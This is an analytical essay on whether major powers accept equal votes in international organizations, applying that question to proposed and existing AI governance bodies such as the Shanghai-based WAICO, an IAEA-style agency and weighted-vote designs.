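If both countries came to see the most dangerous models as essential to their security, they might refuse to join a ban on training them, as the nuclear-armed states refused to join the nuclear ban. But pension funds and foreign governments could put more pressure on AI companies than on makers of warheads, because AI companies depend on private investors and on customers around the world. Many of the largest investors are American, however.

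Tax is the better comparison for rules on how companies sell and use AI. A government can tax or restrict a service sold to its own citizens even if the company's home country has not joined a treaty. Canada's retreat shows how hard this can be for a country that depends on American trade. A joint convention might make it easier for governments to resist American pressure.

China voted for the Law of the Sea Convention and has stayed in the tax talks, so of today's two AI powers, only the United States opposed the majority in those cases. Both countries stayed out of the nuclear ban, which has done the least to change its opponents' behavior. Their joint absence may not be the main reason, since governments guard nuclear weapons more closely than mining rights or tax revenue. If governments came to value frontier AI as highly as nuclear weapons, a majority would have to expect an AI treaty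 to change its opponents' behavior just as little.

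## Do major powers accept equal votes only when decisions do not bind?

The United States refused to join a seabed authority in which member states with equal votes could have given orders to mining companies, but it has stayed in the General Assembly, where most decisions are recommendations. Cases like these suggest that major powers accept equal votes only when the decisions do not bind them.

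In this section, "equal votes" means equal votes under majority rule, because a unanimity rule gives each state a veto as well as an equal vote. A major power "accepts" equal votes if it joins or stays in an organization knowing that others can outvote it.

A single major power that accepted binding majority decisions in a body with equal votes would refute the claim that major powers accept equal votes only when decisions do not bind. The usual reason for believing the claim is that being outvoted on a recommendation does a state little harm. If a major power rejected a purely advisory body with equal votes, that would cast doubt on this reason but would not refute the claim.

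### The reasoning in numbers

Suppose a state accepts equal voting when

B > p × C × d

B is the benefit of having many members, p is the chance that the others outvote the state, C is what carrying out the decision in full would cost the state, and d is the share of the decision it would actually have to carry out. The figures below are invented for illustration, and amounts are in dollars a year.

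| Decision | Benefit (B) | Chance of losing (p) | Full cost (C) | Compliance (d) | Expected cost | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report recommending safety rules | 50 million | 50% | 1 billion | 1% | 5 million | Yes |
| Budget | 50 million | 50% | 100 million | 80% | 40 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Limit on AI training | 1 billion | 50% | 100 billion | 80% | 40 billion | No |

The state accepts the binding budget because the sums are small. If its chance of losing rose to 70 per cent, the expected cost would be $56 million and it would refuse. It would accept the limit on AI training only if either its chance of losing fell below 1.25 per cent, which in practice would require a veto, or it valued a limit that everyone observed at more than $40 billion a year.

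Legal force affects only d, the degree of compliance. Since the three factors multiply, a state can also accept binding decisions if it seldom loses or if losing does it little harm. The claim that major powers accept equal votes only when decisions do not bind therefore covers one of three ways to make equal votes tolerable.

### What studies of voting rules have found

The right-hand side of the inequality is roughly what Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, call exploitation costs. They treat a body's power to bind as one of several design choices, alongside thresholds, weighted votes and separate chambers. A government that fears being outvoted can therefore ask for a veto, more votes or a body with less power to bind. A worldwide AI body would have a very mixed membership. According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes also predict that mixed organizations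 will have stricter voting rules than those made up only of rich states, because similar states have less to fear from one another.

Posner and Sykes blame bad voting rules less on great-power politics than on the difficulty of designing good ones. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on a question at a price that rises with the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs one credit and ten cost a hundred. A state with much at stake could then outweigh several that hardly care. They concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test it on a large set of organizations.

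Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, looked for the founding rules of 334 organizations that states created between 1944 and 2005, and found them for 266. For each, they recorded only the rule its highest organ used for ordinary substantive decisions, and classed it as unanimity, majority rule with equal votes, or weighted voting.

An organization's purpose made a large difference to its voting rule, and its size also mattered. Other things being equal, a bank or fund was 76 percentage points more likely to have weighted votes, and a security organization was 48 points more likely to require unanimity. Leaving aside banks, security bodies and other special types, an organization with five founders had about an even chance of requiring unanimity, while one with more than forty was over 90 per cent likely to choose majority rule.

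Blake and Payton found that having a major power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by only 8 percentage points, from a low base. So major powers do not routinely insist on extra votes. But Blake and Payton did not record whether an organization's decisions bind, and the effect could differ greatly between organizations whose decisions bind and those whose decisions do not.

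The closest thing to a direct comparison is Zamora's *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980), which separates bodies that mainly make recommendations from bodies that carry out a task, such as lending money. By Forethought's summary, Zamora found that the advisory bodies used simple voting procedures, while the others had more formal safeguards to keep the support of influential members. He also cites a 1971 study of 80 governmental organizations, some of them national, which found that those deciding vital issues were the most likely to have weighted votes and high thresholds. He adds that the US State Department used to prefer equal votes with high majority requirements for many advisory bodies, because weighted voting was complicated.

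This pattern fits the claim, but Zamora compared only selected economic bodies and did no statistical test. Many of the task-oriented bodies also lend money contributed by their members, so governments may have wanted weighted votes to protect their capital, whether or not decisions were binding.

One of his examples shows that rich states sometimes accept much less than control. When governments set up the International Fund for Agricultural Development in 1976, developing countries asked for one state, one vote and did not get it. Instead, the rich countries, the oil exporters and the other developing countries each received 600 votes as a group. The last group got a third of the votes after pledging about $9 million of the $1 billion total, less than 1 per cent.

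*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) measures the authority of 72 organizations as it stood in 2010. Its "pooling" score covers six kinds of decision, including policy, budgets and the admission of members. An organization scores highest if a majority can decide, the decision binds, and no state has to ratify it. Because the score combines the voting rule with legal force, it cannot show on its own whether organizations with equal votes tend to have weak powers.

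Some of their results still fit the claim. The IMF and the World Bank, which weight their votes, have the highest scores, and organizations with weighted votes or reserved seats tend to score somewhat higher than others. But the IMO, the UN shipping agency, is in the top tenth, and its assembly has equal votes. Organizations in which one member is far stronger than the rest also pool about as much authority as others do. If dominant states generally refused to let majorities bind them, those organizations should score lower.

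None of these four works tests the link directly. A proper test would need data on how each organization distributes votes, which decisions bind, how a member can get out of them, and which major powers joined. Hooghe and Marks coded voting rules, legal force and ratification separately before combining them into a score, so another researcher could use the separate codes for much of this test.

### Equal votes that bind

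Major powers belong to some organizations where equal votes produce binding decisions, so the claim is false if taken literally. The UN General Assembly's budget and the Universal Postal Union's rates bind even members that voted against them.

When the United States accepted majority voting on the UN budget in 1945, it had little reason to expect defeat, because 20 of the 51 founding members were Latin American states that usually voted with it. It lost this advantage as former colonies joined. By then it had more to lose by leaving, and it could withhold money when it disliked a result. In the Universal Postal Union, it could threaten to leave.

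States also accept binding majorities where they mostly want the same thing. Hooghe and Marks give the example of the organization for international rail transport, which had 47 members in 2010. It decides by simple majority, and its decisions are partly binding. Trains cannot easily cross borders without common standards, and a standard seldom does much harm to a government that dislikes it.

The right to leave makes a binding vote less risky. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members can be outvoted than where decisions need unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states, which might otherwise fear joining. A strong state can use the same clause, and its departure usually damages the organization more than a weak state's would. In the inequality, an exit clause lowers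 d, because a state can leave before a decision that harms it takes full effect.

States other than major powers also fear being outvoted. Payton, who co-created the voting-rule dataset, argues in separate work that states expecting to be in the minority push for consensus whether or not they are powerful. Blake and Payton mention the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced bauxite, the ore for aluminium. Australia was the only developed country among the founders, and the others agreed to require unanimity to get it to join. Australia was not a major power, but it had a lot of bauxite. A small state with nothing the others needed would have had the same fear but probably would not have obtained a veto.

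### Weak because equal, or equal because weak?

Even if equal votes and weak powers tend to go together, it isn't obvious which causes which. Zamora's notes contain an example of causation in each direction. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create the UN Capital Development Fund, a lender that they would control. Rich countries withheld their money, partly because of the voting rule, and the fund failed, so equal votes helped make the body weak. The reverse happened when the State Department used to prefer equal votes in advisory bodies. Those bodies were already weak, so a complicated fight over how to weight votes was not worth having.

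A large membership may also lead to both majority rule and a vague mandate. Large organizations tend to adopt majority rule because they could rarely decide anything if every member had to agree. Their mandates may end up vague because they have to satisfy so many different governments.

The existing data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Hooghe and Marks checked whether authority affects the size and remit of organizations, but not whether it affects the distribution of votes. Blake and Payton recorded only the voting rules each organization had at its founding, and they say that organizations very rarely change their voting system.

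That last observation partly answers the question. When governments found an organization, they negotiate votes and powers together, so neither has to come first. Later, equal voting is hard to change, so a major power that dislikes it has to work on something easier, such as the body's money or powers, or the practice of calling votes. This is roughly what happened when GATT's members stopped voting.

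### The bodies the United States left in 2026

The United States has opposed bodies that only advise, which suggests that major powers object to more than legal force. It has opposed the UN's AI panel, which cannot bind anyone. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the 66 bodies that President Trump ordered the government to leave in January 2026, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The list includes bodies that cannot give orders to governments, such as the expert panels on climate change and biodiversity, the UN University, and the International Law Commission, which drafts texts that states may later adopt as treaties.

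The list also includes the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a nearly pure case of equal votes and weak powers. According to Zamora, 116 of its 154 members were developing countries by 1980, enough to outvote the rest even if a decision needed a two-thirds majority. The United States took part for about sixty years, as the claim would predict, but then decided to stop, even though UNCTAD still had no power to bind it.

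The United States has stayed in several bodies that make binding rules. CSIS's *Opting Out*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, lists the IMO, ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union. Lee and Amiri (2026) report in *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations* that American officials told the Associated Press they wanted to spend money on influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China.

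The withdrawals are less drastic than the list suggests. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, the president's memorandum instructs officials to pursue withdrawal but does not itself withdraw the country from anything. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. UN-Water and UN-Oceans are only coordinating mechanisms, so leaving them, according to CSIS, means missing the next meeting. The 66 bodies together received less than 3 per cent of what the United States gave international organizations in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful are on the list.

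That last count comes from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which also provides the best long-run evidence. It found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from other members' or when their power was declining. A rising state has reason to wait, because it can bargain from a stronger position later. States were not systematically more likely to leave organizations with more authority or tougher enforcement.

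This is evidence against the idea that binding force itself drives states away, but it is weaker than it may seem, because a state that fears an organization's authority may never join, or may join only after securing a veto or extra votes. The organizations it could later leave would then be ones it had already judged safe. The findings fit the inequality better than the simple claim, since a state whose views have moved away from the majority's will lose more often, whether or not the decisions are binding.

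### Why a recommendation can be costly

The inequality includes only the cost of a state's own compliance. But other governments may follow a recommendation even if that state ignores it. Suppose they respond to the report in the table by passing safety rules that cost the state's AI companies $100 million a year in foreign markets. Adding half of that, for the 50 per cent chance of losing the vote, raises the expected cost from $5 million to $55 million, more than the $50 million benefit.

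Leaving does not prevent this harm, however, because the other members can publish the report anyway. A government worried about the report's effects abroad would do better to stay and change the text, unless it thought its absence would discredit the body. This may be why the United States voted against appointing the AI panel rather than ignoring it.

A recommendation can also put a subject on the agenda. The General Assembly's 1970 seabed declaration was not binding, but twelve years later a conference adopted a treaty built on the same principle. A government that expects to dislike a later treaty has some reason to oppose the declaration that could lead to it.

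Some governments fear that soft law, meaning texts without legal force, will become binding customary law. CSIS says the Trump administration sees norm-setting purely as a constraint, and warns that norms could develop without American influence and later limit American action. But a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it. A government worried about custom therefore has good reason to vote no and explain its objection, but little reason to stop participating.

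Domestic politics explains more of the list. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites national interests, security, prosperity and sovereignty. Yet CSIS finds the withdrawals concentrated on gender and climate, subjects on which the administration had already taken dramatic action at home. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that some politicians win votes by presenting exit as a defence of the national interest, although they find no consistent link between populism or nationalism and withdrawal over the past century. Neither politics nor law does much to explain the withdrawal from a study group on lead and zinc, which officials probably did not think worth keeping.

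Domestic politics also affects what powers governments grant in the first place. Hooghe and Marks found that organizations with a single policy area typically depart from unanimity on three or four of the six kinds of decision, while those with twenty areas do so on only one. They argue that a broad remit is more likely to produce a decision that angers voters at home, so governments keep their vetoes. AI affects jobs, schools, weapons and trade, so by this reasoning majority rule would be harder to get in a body responsible for all of AI than in one that only set technical standards for testing models.

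### What major powers will accept

The evidence suggests that major powers accept equal votes under majority rule when they expect to lose rarely, when losing would do them little harm, or when they can avoid much of the harm by opting out, withholding money or leaving. When they expect to be outvoted on decisions that would harm them and are hard to escape, they demand a veto, extra votes or reserved seats, or they stay out. Making decisions non-binding is the most common way to limit the harm, but it is not necessary for their acceptance, as the UN budget shows, nor always sufficient, as UNCTAD now shows.

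The evidence for this version is case histories and indirect statistics, mostly about one country. China has objected less to equal votes, but it has also been in the minority far less often, so its record does not show how it would react to losing regularly. A limit on training frontier models would be a hard test for both countries, because they would give up a lot and, if the limit worked, could not easily evade it. They might still accept equal votes on it if they feared an uncontrolled race more than being outvoted.

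## Equal votes in an AI body: the Shanghai organization and the wider argument

China has founded an AI organization in which the other members could outvote it. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. China had proposed it the year before as a "useful supplement" to the UN that would respect sovereignty and equality, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

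### The founding agreement

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement article by article. WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and includes every member, so it does the job of an assembly in other organizations. It elects its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement leaves the chair's powers to the rules of procedure.

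Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's tasks are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source development, and promote global governance in step with the UN. Magliveras, who lists these tasks, thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, but the tasks make this look unlikely. A council that aligns standards can recommend them, though none of these tasks involves ordering a government to change its laws or open a data centre to inspectors.

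Members must pay dues, which the Council sets according to each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union. The Union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed members. The Council may also consider how rich a country is. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues.

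Any state can apply to join, which leaves out Taiwan, and the Council decides on applications.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The first 29 signatories were China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to a Reuters count in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all of them as countries of the Global South, though the term fits Russia and Serbia only loosely.

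Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and no other country appears to have ratified it by early December.

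The United States and its close allies stayed out. India's World does not expect any strongly Western-aligned country to join. India did not sign either, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, although Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia did. Magliveras suggests the European Union will never be interested because it has its own AI law. That cannot be the whole reason, since European countries have extensive aviation law and still belong to ICAO. Distrust of an organization that China designed and hosts seems a better explanation.

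The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its declaration is not binding. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so a country can evidently belong to both.

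### How China could lose a vote

Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table applies these rules to different numbers of members.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if all vote | Allies China needs to block if all vote |
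|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 12 |
| 100 | 67 | 45 | 67 | 33 |

If all 38 founding members ratify, 18 of them could make a decision at a poorly attended meeting. China could be outvoted, since its vote counts the same as Dominica's.

Magliveras gives 13 votes as the figure for an organization of 29 members. With 20 members present and voting, 13 is only 65 per cent, so the correct number is 14. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 abstained. He also worries that in an organization of three members, a single vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if every other member present abstained, because a vote of one to one fails.

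The quorum could be more useful to China than its vote. If exactly 26 of the 38 members attended, the minimum for a quorum, China would need eight allies to vote a proposal down. But if it walked out, only 25 would remain, and the Council could not decide. This assumes that the rules of procedure will require a quorum at the moment of voting. Any other member present could do the same, so a meeting that only just met the quorum would give each of them something close to a veto.

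African members could also block decisions. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania brought the number of African signatories to at least 13, the number of no votes needed to defeat a proposal if all 38 members voted. But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought that few African countries had taken part, which is fair if one compares the first ten African signatories with the continent's 54 countries.

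These numbers are hypothetical until more states ratify. WAICO's first members will be China and the first two other signatories to ratify, and those two could outvote China.

### Why China accepts equal votes

China is unlikely to lose votes often in WAICO, or to suffer much if it does. The organization's members are mostly friendly to China, its tasks include little that could hurt a Chinese company, and military AI is outside its remit. Members first try to decide by consensus, and one that is still unhappy can leave after a year.

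China also has advantages that do not depend on votes. The Secretariat will be in Shanghai, and China is likely to be the main supplier of the models and training that other members want. Chatham House reports that China plans to offer some 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A member could vote against China and still take up these places, but it would have to consider whether China would offer as many the following year.

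Beijing probably hopes that WAICO will benefit it most outside the organization itself. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from building infrastructure and setting technical standards to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that the organization may serve China mainly by "building a standing constituency for its UN positions" and by opening markets for Chinese AI. If 37 other members voted with China in the General Assembly, they would supply well over a third of the 97 votes needed for a simple majority. Equal votes make such a constituency easier to recruit. China's appeal to members rests on the complaint that a few countries dominate AI, and weighted votes would have undermined that appeal.

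China chose weighted votes for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. It holds roughly a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that require a three-quarters majority. Votes are weighted because the bank lends out its members' capital, and China contributed the most. The contrast with the Shanghai organization suggests that China has no general commitment to equal voting and accepts it where it has little to lose.

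Members could still disagree with China over access to its models. Many use Chinese models because anyone can download and adapt them, but Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to do so (Chatham House, citing the Financial Times). Since WAICO is supposed to encourage open-source development, members could propose a resolution asking China to keep its models open. If all 38 members voted, 26 could pass it against China's wishes. China could probably ignore the resolution, but that would be embarrassing because it presents its models as a public good.

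It is too early to say whether WAICO will matter. Blablová sees it for now as a container for activities that China already pursues with individual countries, and some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues called it an optics exercise. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, takes it more seriously, arguing that training officials, setting standards and convening governments gradually shape what people accept as best practice. WAICO could therefore spread state control of information without giving orders. If he is right, China's influence will depend little on how the Council votes.

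### Do states that bear the risks deserve a vote?

An AI body that included both leading powers, and could restrict what they build, would be a much harder case. The simplest argument for equal votes there is that everyone is exposed to the risks. Someone could use an American or Chinese model to help develop a cyberattack or an engineered disease that harms people in Malawi, whose government had no say over the model.

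Most governments have had little part in making international rules for AI. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed, compared seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Only G7 members could have taken part in all seven, because one was a G7 statement. The 118 countries would have a simple majority in the General Assembly, though they would be eleven votes short of two-thirds.

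Guterres drew on the same concern in Shanghai when he said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments have since gone some way towards this. Tanner and colleagues describe the Global Dialogue of July 2026, which the General Assembly set up, as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, along with companies and researchers. But a country can have a seat without a vote, and the fact that 118 countries were left out does not show that countries should have equal votes.

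Critics reply that people bear the risks, not states. If everyone exposed to AI deserves a say, it is odd to give India the same vote as Tuvalu. A government's vote may also not reflect what its citizens want, particularly where they cannot vote it out. This is a strong objection to equal votes, but weighting votes by population would fix only the mismatch between votes and population, not the problem of unrepresentative governments. China, whose citizens cannot choose their government in competitive elections, would gain more than almost any other country.

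The EU's Council of ministers offers a compromise. Forethought notes that many of its decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Applied to the UN's membership, this rule would require 107 states with 65 per cent of the world's people. The 129 least populous countries could no longer pass a proposal alone, because they have only about 9 per cent of the population. The United States and China, with 22 per cent, could block a proposal only if another large country such as India joined them. Under equal votes and a two-thirds majority, they would need 63 allies. The rule would make decisions more representative, but because it gives no weight to computing power, it would not make the two leading countries any more likely to obey them.

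### Legitimacy and compliance

A second argument for equal votes is that rules made by two states would lack legitimacy. The United States and China could agree to limit the training of frontier models and apply the limit to everyone. They might want to prevent a disaster, but the limit would also stop anyone else from catching up. Brazil or Indonesia could not tell whether safety or protecting their lead had mattered more to the two powers, and states that suspected a cartel would have less reason to help enforce the rule. A vote would at least force the two powers to persuade other governments that the limit served them too.

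Forethought summarizes a survey in which people who work at international organizations saw more legitimacy in regional bodies, in bodies that gave access to groups other than states, and in diplomacy that involved real deliberation. They also thought that consensus rules made organizations worse at solving problems. Equal voting is not among the factors in the summary, so the survey does not bear directly on it. Staff may also judge legitimacy differently from the governments and citizens affected by the decisions.

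The practical reply is that legitimacy would not give an AI body the power to stop a training run in Texas. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier training, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover very little of it. Someone who mainly wants to prevent dangerous models might reasonably prefer an unfair rule if both countries would obey it and neither would obey a fair one.

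Supporters of a wider body can answer that other countries could use trade as leverage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify whether each country regulates its AI companies properly. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could restrict exports of AI chips to those countries. This would give many states some power over a country that hosted a leading laboratory, though it would work best against a small one. The United States could retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge. A ban on everything made with the help of American AI would also be very costly for the countries that imposed it.

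The need for compliance is a reason to require the two hosts' consent, but not to take votes away from everyone else. A body could require both a broad majority and the agreement of the leading AI states, although that would give those states the kind of veto that most governments disliked in 1945.

### Would a majority trade safety for access?

Critics of equal voting also fear that poorer countries would use their majority to trade away safety rules for access to AI. The government of a country with few doctors may reasonably care more about a cheap medical model than about a distant risk from a more advanced one. If the leading companies offered the medical model in exchange for dropping a testing requirement, a majority might accept, and the whole world would bear the added risk.

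Consultations before the July Dialogue gave this fear some support. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's tasks also emphasize building capacity. Its founding agreement mentions safe and trustworthy AI, but Chinese officials have mostly promoted the organization as a way to spread the technology.

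The ranking covers governments in general, so it does not show that poor ones cared less about safety than rich ones, and a government can rank safety second without trading it away. Some of the capacity that governments want would also make AI safer. A country without engineers cannot test a model before its hospitals use it, or investigate when something goes wrong.

A body that gave the United States and China most of the votes might trade safety for speed. At the July Dialogue, the American representative emphasized adoption and economic growth, and Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. States without frontier AI have less to gain from the race between the United States and China, so they could be better judges of a limit on it, but they would judge poorly if they sold their votes.

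Open models sharpen the conflict. Developing countries like them because they are cheap and nobody can cut off a copy that a user has already downloaded, but this also means that nobody can recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous. Blablová mentions studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and she hopes that WAICO will encourage stricter testing. A vote on whether to delay a popular open model until it passed such tests would help show whether a majority of developing countries would put safety ahead of access.

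### Votes in proposals for an AI agency

Published proposals for an AI agency tend to cover its tasks in much more detail than how votes would be divided among its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, from an expert commission to a joint project for safety research, and organizes them by function. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, starts from a coalition led by the United States and China. The UN's advisory body did not recommend an agency in 2024 but left the possibility open.

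The most popular model for an AI body has been the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested something like it for superintelligence in May 2023, and Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by it. Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which needs a two-thirds majority on finances, amendments and suspensions. Most of the power lies with a Board of 35 governors, who also have one vote each and usually decide by simple majority.

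The IAEA's founders protected the nuclear powers through the rules for filling its Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates about a third of its successors, choosing the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", both worldwide and within their regions. The General Conference elects the rest. The leading states therefore do not have to win an election, unlike at ICAO. An AI agency that copied this clause would keep the United States and China on its board for as long as they led in AI, but they would have only two votes out of 35. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia among the three opposed. Neither China nor Russia had a veto, though the decision placed no new duties on them.

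Other designs give the leading powers more power. Forethought, which reviewed older organizations partly with a joint AI project in mind, was struck by Intelsat, the satellite communications organization founded in 1964. The United States had the technology to build the system alone but wanted the goodwill that an international one would bring. Under the first agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, or 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The United States therefore could not be outvoted, and though it needed some European support at first, it could act without it after 60 days. With two leading powers, the same rule would give each a veto.

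The United States and China already belong to a technology project with unequal votes, the ITER fusion reactor in France. Members' votes depend on their contributions, so the EU has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 per cent. Many important questions, including the budget and the admission of new members, require a unanimous decision. This arrangement suits a few partners that are paying for a machine, but it would be far harder to run with 193 members, most of which could contribute almost nothing.

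A less familiar model is the World Bank's agency for investment guarantees, where rich countries as a group and developing countries as a group each have half of the votes. An AI body could similarly give a quarter of its votes to the United States and a quarter to China, and divide the rest equally among the other 191 states. If every state voted and proposals needed a two-thirds majority, the two powers could block anything together, but neither could do so alone. A proposal supported by only one of them would need 160 of the other states, while a proposal supported by both would need 64. Each of the other states would have about half the weight it has in the General Assembly, where its vote is rarely decisive anyway.

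Developing countries might still refuse, because they would have to accept in writing that they counted for less. Forethought thinks weighted votes are feasible among Western allies and points out that most opposition to them has come from developing countries. The two leading powers might also refuse, since either could lose to the other.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the call. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, its last session under its present mandate.

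A year is very little time, given that UN members spent most of the first week of their tax talks arguing about the voting rule. Tanner and colleagues report that experts doubted the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open model causes an incident. In July, the two governments were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump. If they reached an agreement, the other 191 members could vote on whether to endorse it but would probably have little chance to change it.
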